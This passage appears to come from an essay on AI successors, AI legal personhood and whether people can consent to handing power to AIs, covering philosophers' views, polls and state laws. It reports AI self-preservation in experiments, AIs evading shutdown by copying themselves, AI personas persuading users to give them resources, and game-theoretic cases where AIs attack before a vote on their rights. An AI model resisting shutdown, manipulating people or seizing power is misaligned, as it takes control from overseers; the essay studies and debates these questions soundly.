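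But a racist could drop the excuses and say only that these are his people. His loyalty would be more honest but just as ugly, so the lack of excuses can't be what makes loyalty to humans acceptable. A better test is how the loyalty affects everyone else. Parents may buy more birthday presents for their own child than for a neighbour's, but they may not steal the other child's presents. By this test, people may want humanity to continue, have children for that reason and keep places where human life goes on, but they may not enslave AIs to achieve this if those AIs are our moral equals. Loyalty to humans is therefore compatible with equal rights for AIs, as long as legal equality doesn't require people to be equally fond of everyone.

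Williams also imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who decide, for good reasons, that the world would be better without us. He thought the right response to a human who agreed with them was to ask whose side he was on. This is persuasive against an AI that wanted to remove people for the good of the universe. It is less relevant to the story, where no one is removing anybody. Perhaps the last generation should have had children out of loyalty, but it is unclear to whom they owed it, since children who never existed have no complaint. The closest comparison may be with the last speakers of a language who bring up their children in another one. They wrong nobody, but they may still be right to feel that they are letting something be lost.

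Williams's argument can persuade only people who share the loyalty to humanity. The AI company researcher Samuel met, who was content for no humans to survive, might say he feels closer to AIs than to future humans. Williams could call him a traitor, but couldn't show that he had made a mistake.

### What would count as carrying on?

So far, "humanity" has meant biological humans, but some philosophers use the word more broadly. Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is about risks to humanity's future, would include any new kind of moral agent we create. Torres points out that two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction even if one of them would be content for machines to replace us.

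Finneron-Burns tests the definitions on four cases. The answers depend on whether humanity is defined as a species or as a set of things that humans can do and enjoy, such as reasoning, culture and flourishing.

| What happens | Humanity as a species | Humanity as reason, culture and flourishing | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few survivors can feed themselves but never rebuild | Survives | Has ended | Has ended |
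| A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason | Survives | Has ended | Has ended |
| Everyone leads a wretched life from now on | Survives | Has ended | Has ended |
| Flourishing AIs or uploaded minds replace all humans | Has ended | Survives | Has ended |

She thinks humanity needs both human bodies and the things that make human life worthwhile. To explain why bodies matter, she borrows Williams's idea that we feel kinship with our own kind. She concludes that a future of intelligent machines without humans would be no better than extinction. But kinship doesn't require that conclusion. A childless woman may wish she had had a daughter and still be glad to leave her house to a friend's daughter rather than let it fall down.

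Kinship also comes in degrees, which matters because our descendants may differ greatly from us. Samuel notes in Vox that "human" has never been a fixed category, since farming changed our diet and our diet changed our jaws. Barnett likewise argues that humanity will not stay fixed in any scenario. If so, the fair comparison is between a future of AIs and one in which people change a great deal anyway, perhaps through genetic engineering or brain implants.

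Gradual change is different from replacement. Latin turned into Italian over centuries as parents talked to their children, and each generation understood the one before. Etruscan died out without descendants as its speakers took up Latin, leaving little more than inscriptions and a few borrowed words. Slowly altered humans would be to us as Italian is to Latin. AIs are harder to place. They learn to speak and reason largely from human writing, which is more than the Romans took from Etruscan, but they may not care about the things people wrote about.

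If the last generation in the original story uploaded their minds instead of dying, biological humanity would still end, but every individual would live on, provided the copies really were the same people. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler calls this a "benign" form of extinction, unlike the "malignant" kind in which the individuals disappear too. Someone who cares only about individual people should prefer uploading to the story's ending, while someone who agrees with Finneron-Burns would see the same loss in both.

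### Silicon successors for a dead planet

Replacement is a different question if humans can't survive anyway. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) restate their proposal that humans leave behind silicon-based successors if Earth becomes completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. The successors would be new beings that inherited human-like ways of thinking, not uploads of particular people.

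Erler objected that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction, but he accepted that people who can't be certain of succeeding may be wise to have a plan for failure. He had more serious doubts about whether the plan would work if AI caused the extinction. A superintelligence that turned against us would probably want the successors' computers for itself. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that a network of successors might be ready to fight back. But AIs strong enough to defeat such an enemy should also be strong enough to save the humans, so successors would not be needed.

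Lavazza and Vilaça had also suggested that a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might itself be a reasonably satisfactory successor. Erler thought this unlikely. In the usual scenarios, people build the AI as a tool and it pursues its task in a perverse way, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly. There is little reason to expect such a system to have the qualities we would want in a successor.

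Erler's other main worry was that the successors might be unconscious, which Lavazza and Vilaça seemed to allow. He asked how many of us would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even if we played the piano superbly or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. Few people would, and it is hard to see why a whole civilisation in this state would be worth much more. Erler thought the case for creating the successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

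The philosopher Walter Glannon raised a different problem, that successors given only our best traits and built to make the right moral decisions might lack the freedom to go wrong. Lavazza and Vilaça replied that even advanced machines would not be infallible. Glannon's question matters to anyone who hopes that AIs will inherit human culture. Successors that could only agree with us would not fully continue that culture, because it includes arguing about what is right and sometimes getting it badly wrong.

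### Loss, transition or inheritance

Unlike in the story, humans survive in the coexistence proposals. Under Barnett's arrangement or Assadi's, people could go on having children and teaching them. That might be enough for Frick and Cohen, since neither philosopher's reason for valuing humanity's survival requires humans to own most of the world or govern it. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people and hardly any say over the world's affairs, yet Icelanders still write novels in their own language. A small human minority that lived well could also sustain what is valuable about humanity.

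Scheffler's argument is harder to reconcile with the proposals. The researcher in his example loses heart because nobody will be there to finish her work. In a society where AIs do nearly all the research, somebody will finish it, but her own contribution may make no difference. People could then lose interest in their projects even though humanity survived. This could happen with or without AI rights.

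Someone with an equivalence view would look only for suffering and early death. If nobody suffered, they would see a transition like any other and would not object to it just because it replaced humans. Finneron-Burns's readers would watch the size of the human population and how well it lived. A stable community of flourishing humans would reassure them, but they would see a steady fall in births as the beginning of a loss, even if every couple were content. They might support equal rights for AIs as long as the law also reserved enough land and energy for humans to raise families.

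Someone who thinks humanity's survival matters in itself has an extra reason to care about the risk of war with AIs. If, as Salib and Goldstein argue, rights make such a war less likely, this person should want those rights more than someone who counts only the lives of people now alive. But this person also has more to lose if their argument is wrong and rights help a hostile AI grow too strong to resist.

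People who accept AIs as heirs can see the proposals as inheritance, but only if the AIs carry on something humans care about. Salib and Goldstein would extend rights even to misaligned AIs. Their hypothetical AI that wants only to discover prime numbers could keep every contract it signed and come to own most of the world. Its success would be lawful, but it would carry on at most one human interest, number theory. Someone who hopes for heirs therefore has to ask what the AIs value, as well as whether they obey the law.

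## Can consent separate sharing power from handing it over?

In Barnett's peaceful transition, humans hand over power willingly. If they do, the transition differs from a takeover as a gift differs from a theft, even if humans end up with the same small share of the world.

Suppose a country's parliament gives AIs the right to own property after an honest debate and a fair vote. Wealth then grows as in the earlier example, so humans hold 90% of it after ten years, 44% after twenty and 6.5% after thirty. Their influence over jobs, newspapers and laws also shrinks, though nobody breaks the law. Did the country's people consent to this outcome?

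### One vote and thirty years

Perhaps 55% of voters supported the law. Democracies routinely bind losing minorities, who usually accept this because they may win next time. People in other countries, though, had no vote. Chesterman expects that if one state made AIs legal persons, other states would probably recognise them too. AIs that grew rich under one country's law could then buy land in countries where nobody had voted on it.

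The voters agreed that AIs could own things, but they didn't agree to the 6.5% figure, which wasn't on the ballot, just as someone who lets a lodger use the kitchen hasn't agreed to move out. Barnett and Assadi would inform voters better than most politicians would, because they openly predict that humans will lose their dominance. But nobody can tell voters how large the loss will be, because it depends on how well people's investments keep up. People do consent to uncertain things, such as drug trials, but volunteers can usually leave a trial, while voters may not be able to reverse their decision.

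AIs might also campaign for the law. In an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. He says that some personas of OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o already persuade people to give them resources and to argue for AI rights. Campaigning does not in itself make consent invalid, since women campaigned for the vote and their victory was valid. But if a campaigner could talk people into almost anything, people's agreement would be poor evidence that they had understood the proposal.

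Voters might instead refuse while a neighbouring country accepts. If the two economies start equal, and the neighbour's grows by 10% a year while theirs grows by 2%, the neighbour's will be nearly ten times as large after thirty years. Some governments may well accept. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times. Brakel notes that Milei also admitted that letting AIs use their own judgement carried real risks.

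Courts will usually cancel a contract that someone signed because the other party threatened them, but not one they signed because of economic hardship. By that standard, voters who gave AIs rights so their country could keep up with a neighbouring one did consent. Yet they might have preferred that neither country do it, and only an international agreement could have offered them that choice. If Barnett and his co-founders are right that nobody can prevent full automation, people can accept it willingly without really being able to choose it.

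In year 10 parliament could still repeal the law. By year 30 the banks, power stations and police computers probably depend on AIs. Chesterman asks whether humanity will by then "still control the pen" that decides who counts as a legal person. Leaving the law in place renews the country's consent in year 10 but probably not in year 30, even though the parliament and the law are the same, and people may not notice when this changes.

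A woman born in year 5 is 25 by then and has never had a say that counted. People usually defend old laws by saying that the young can change them, but she can't. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every law should lapse after nineteen years, so that no generation could bind the next. In the example, AIs come to own as much as humans in year 19.

She may also have gained from the law, through better medicine or higher living standards. Refusing would have bound the next generation too, since people would have died waiting for a cure without having agreed to the delay. But a country that refuses can still accept later, and acceptance may be impossible to reverse.

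### Who could ever choose a handover?

Kulveit doesn't think a handover is always wrong. In his appendix, he says that humans could become far more intelligent and wise, individually and together, and should improve themselves first. If humanity at its most competent then reflected and decided to hand over power, this would be very different from what he calls "handover to moloch", a handover that results from competition and that nobody chose.

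He argues that people alive today have no moral right to make an extinction-level choice for all potential future humans, or against the wishes of ancestors who struggled to get us here. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone trying to bring about replacement would mainly have to use force or trickery.

The argument about ancestors and future people is too broad, because it would also rule out a handover by a wiser humanity, which would have the same ancestors and would still be deciding for everyone who might come later. Kulveit's point about wisdom is stronger, since people who wait can still hand over power later. But he offers no test for when humanity has become wise enough, and rulers who don't want to share power can always say that the time hasn't come, as colonial governments often did.

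A property law is not an extinction-level choice in itself, so Kulveit's objection applies only if the law makes extinction or something close to it likely. He has argued that people could gradually reach that point without anyone deciding to. If he is right, voters who know this and pass the law anyway can't say they chose only the law.

### What AIs never agreed to

No AI has agreed to live under laws that make it someone's property. This matters only if some AIs are persons, in which case the principle that nobody should be ruled without consent applies to them too. Barnett suggests in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that humans give AIs the autonomy they explicitly request. A critic who objects to AIs ruling people without consent needs to explain why people may rule AIs without it.

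One possible reason is that humans made AIs, though parents also have to stop ruling their children eventually. Another is that an AI's agreement is hard to interpret. One company could train an AI to say it is happy to serve, and another could train one to demand its freedom, so neither statement would tell us much about what the AI would want if nobody had interfered.

Counting consent is also a problem because, as Brakel points out, "one person, one vote" assumes that nobody can mass-produce persons. If each copy of an AI had a vote, someone could outvote a city by making a million copies overnight. Humans and AIs might instead each have a veto over changes to the basic rules, whatever their numbers. Switzerland similarly requires a majority of cantons as well as a majority of voters to amend its constitution. A mutual veto would protect a human minority, but it would also stop humans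 from changing the rules on their own.

People who haven't yet created such AIs have nobody to ask. They can avoid the whole difficulty by not creating them.

### Not making AIs that deserve rights

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 March 2026, takes this approach. A coalition of religious groups, trade unions and campaigners wrote and ratified it, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). One of its 33 principles is that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". Another is that AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". Under the declaration, humans may delegate decisions to AIs, but they should choose whether and how to do so, and should be able to override the result.

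If the only safeguard were a ban on AI personhood, and AIs came to deserve rights, people would have to either wrong them or share power with them. The design rule is meant to prevent this dilemma, because nobody wrongs an AI by never building it. Bales's point that people might reasonably decline to create AIs to whom they would owe influence leads to much the same conclusion.

To obey the rule, developers would have to know which designs to avoid. Barnett thinks the ability to plan is part of what makes an AI deserve freedom, but companies will want AIs that can plan because they can do more work. If the criterion is consciousness instead, developers have no reliable test for it. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AIs would have some form of inner experience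 within a decade.

Regulators could forbid features that are easier to check. The declaration already opposes AIs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without supervision or resist being shut down. These features also help make AIs dangerous, so an effective ban would remove much of the need for Salib and Goldstein's scheme.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, thinks the dilemma can't arise, because nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer. She argues that anything people can manufacture and copy quickly would become "just a vector of power for capital" if given legal responsibility. Her worry about capital is plausible even if she is wrong about peers, since rich people could make as many legal persons as they could afford. But she asserts the claim about peers in a short letter, and anyone who doubts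 it still needs an answer to the dilemma.

Suppose a laboratory builds an AI that deserves personhood, breaking one of the declaration's rules. The other rule would still deny the AI any legal status, so its owner could delete it. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, but a child cloned illegally would still have rights. We can forbid people to create a being and still owe that being something once it exists. Kulveit, who also firmly opposes replacement, thinks it is unsound to flatly deny that AIs could matter morally, and expects AIs to undermine such denials by arguing for themselves.

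Giving the AI full rights would also have a drawback, because anyone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could break the ban on purpose, knowing that the law would then have to free what they had made. A compromise would be to switch the AI off and store it unharmed until people had decided what to do. The AI would lose only time, though it might still try to avoid being caught.

### What voters said

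The Future of Life Institute sponsored an online poll on the declaration's principles, conducted among likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Respondents preferred Statement A to Statement B by 80% to 10%. Statement A described AI that serves people and doesn't replace them, with humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, strong privacy rights and companies accountable for harm. Statement B described fast AI progress in which governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works.

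The institute presents this as a rejection of human replacement, but Statement B didn't propose replacement, and a voter might have chosen A for the sake of children or privacy. The institute's narrower questions are more useful. On control, 77% wanted people to decide what to delegate and to be able to stop AI systems, while 11% preferred to give AI more independence for speed and scale. When asked about individual principles, 83% agreed that powerful AIs must have a mechanism that lets people shut them down promptly, and 69% agreed that developers shouldn't be allowed to build superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

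The institute's summary gives no figure for support of the principle against personhood, but in the June poll that Brakel cites, very few voters favoured rights for AIs. A legislature that granted them now would probably act against most American voters' wishes. Opinion could change, and voters elsewhere may differ.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have already refused to grant AI legal personhood. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) includes a 2022 rule that denies personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising personhood for AI, and also for plants, weather and astronomical objects, among other things. Utah Code defines personhood to include the rights of persons other than individuals, so the ban covers company-style rights as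 well as human ones and would block even Salib and Goldstein's modest scheme.

Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the law firm Orrick, its law excludes AI from the definitions of "person", "human being", "life" and "natural person". In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) found that legislators in North Dakota, which writers often add to the list, removed the ban from their bill before passing it in 2023, leaving only a general definition of "person".

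Other bills have not become law. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action on it after 21 April. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AIs nonsentient. In September a Kentucky legislator proposed a bill to prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

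These laws are weak evidence that the public has considered living alongside AIs and rejected it. Liebman says the sponsor of Idaho's law warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Washington state legislators introduced a bill that includes AI after voters in one city gave a river legal rights. The sponsor of Utah's law said his bill identified personhood as "a human being, and that's it", but companies in Utah are still legal persons. Neither Utah's law nor Idaho's seems to stop people from setting up a company and letting an AI run it.

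Rost objects that such laws close the question permanently, because none expires or requires a scientific review. But a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, is already challenging Utah's law in court as vague and unconstitutional (*Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, 2025). Rost would prefer a ban that lapses after ten years unless legislators renew it, or one they must review if a body such as the US National Academies finds that the science has changed.

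### Could people still switch AIs off?

Yoshua Bengio, who signed the declaration, told The Guardian in December 2025 that giving AIs rights would be a huge mistake. He said that the most advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down".

*Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights* (2026) replies that no legal system treats rights as absolute. Governments imprison people, limit speech to protect children and confine some people with severe mental illness. Canadian courts allow limits on rights if the government can justify them in a free and democratic society. A law could likewise permit a mandatory shutdown if the process were fair, transparent and open to appeal, and the AI had a representative. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) also defends combining rights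 with safety through due process. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that switching an AI off temporarily may do it no permanent harm, so safety might not conflict with its rights.

A dangerous AI might copy itself while waiting for a hearing, so a law could let engineers shut it down first and hold the hearing afterwards, just as police can arrest a suspect before bringing him to a judge. This argument works for temporary shutdowns. Permanent deletion is harder to justify, and many AIs might have reason to think that a temporary shutdown would become permanent.

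Once AIs ran a country's hospitals or electricity grid, pausing them would also hurt people, and a judge weighing the danger from an AI against the certain harm of losing it might hesitate to order a shutdown. That would be just as true if the AIs had no rights. The essay on rights-balancing also concedes that expecting to trick or force a very powerful AI into shutting down is probably naive, and relies instead on the hope that a fair procedure would persuade it to cooperate. So Bengio's objection matters most while people can still shut AIs down, because that is when a legal right could stop them from doing so.

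### Property without votes

As a middle option between no rights and equality, legislators could let AIs own property but not vote. Brakel calls this "thin" personhood. All voters would still be human and would keep the formal power to repeal the law. Brakel opposes thin personhood for AIs, but he thinks adding political rights could lead to problems that legal personhood for companies and rivers never caused.

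Legal personhood that starts with few rights can expand. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026), American companies once had only the powers listed in their charters. Court decisions gradually gave them more, and the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling extended free-speech rights to business companies generally. Nobody voted for this when the first charters were granted. Lawyers for Character.AI, a chatbot company, have already argued that the US constitution protects speech whatever its source. A legislature could list exactly which rights AIs had and forbid courts to add others, but courts can strike down a statute on constitutional grounds.

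AIs without votes could also spend money on politics, unless the law forbade it. Salib and Goldstein's scheme includes such a ban, which would help. But a voter's choices also depend on what she reads and who employs her, and AIs that owned newspapers and factories could affect both without giving a politician anything.

### Rights in stages

Barnett wants legislators to extend AIs' freedoms step by step. This would give people several chances to agree, and by the second or third they would have seen how the earlier steps turned out. It would help only if the stages came quickly enough. If reviews were ten years apart, people in the invented country might see little to worry about at the first review and find at the second that AIs already owned more than half of all wealth.

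Parliament could instead fix a threshold in advance, for instance by barring AIs from acquiring more property once the human share falls to 75%. In the example, that would happen between years 14 and 15, more than four years before AIs owned half. Voters would also know from the beginning how much they were agreeing to lose. But AIs could evade a threshold in the same way as a limit on buying farmland, and as the human share approached the threshold, people who profited from trading with AIs would lobby to change it.

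### Rights that people can withdraw

Letting people cancel the law if they came to regret it would address the worry about consent most directly. But it would also weaken the reason for the law, because trade can keep AIs peaceful only if they expect it to last.

Salib and Goldstein value a successful surprise attack at 5,000 for the AIs and each bargain at 3. Suppose there is an election next month, and the AIs expect 2,000 more bargains, worth 6,000 in total, if their rights survive it and nothing if they don't. If their rights have an even chance of surviving, waiting peacefully is worth 3,000 on average, so the AIs would do better to attack before the vote. Waiting is better only if they think the chance is above about 83%. Regular votes on AI rights, which seem a good way to renew consent, would therefore give AIs that fear losing their rights a reason to attack before each vote.

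The same reasoning favours Rost's idea of a ban that expires. AIs without rights would know that legislators had to reconsider in ten years, so they would have a reason to wait, provided they thought they had a reasonable chance of winning and would still exist by then.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes to the other extreme, proposing that AIs own their weights and the computers they need to exist, and that these rights be as "unalienable" as a human's right to bodily integrity. This would protect AIs from each other and give them less to fear from the next election. But people could never take the rights back, even if most of them came to regret granting them, so the arrangement would fail the test of whether people can undo it.

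Some ways of withdrawing rights would frighten AIs less. Parliament could let existing AIs keep what they had and refuse to license new ones, which would slow the growth of AI wealth but not stop it. It could pay for any property it took, though money is no use to an AI that expects people to delete it. Or it could withdraw rights only from AIs that broke the rules, and only after a hearing, so an AI that meant to obey would have little to fear.

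All of these depend on people being able to enforce the decision. While AIs are weak, people can withdraw the AIs' rights, and the AIs know it. Once AIs are strong enough, the statute might still allow withdrawal, but that would no longer deter them or protect anyone. How long people keep a real choice depends on whether they control something AIs need, such as the supply of advanced chips.

Rights that people can cancel whenever they like therefore provide little of the safety that Salib and Goldstein promise. Rights they can cancel only as a punishment provide more, but would not help the country in the example, because its AIs broke no rules.
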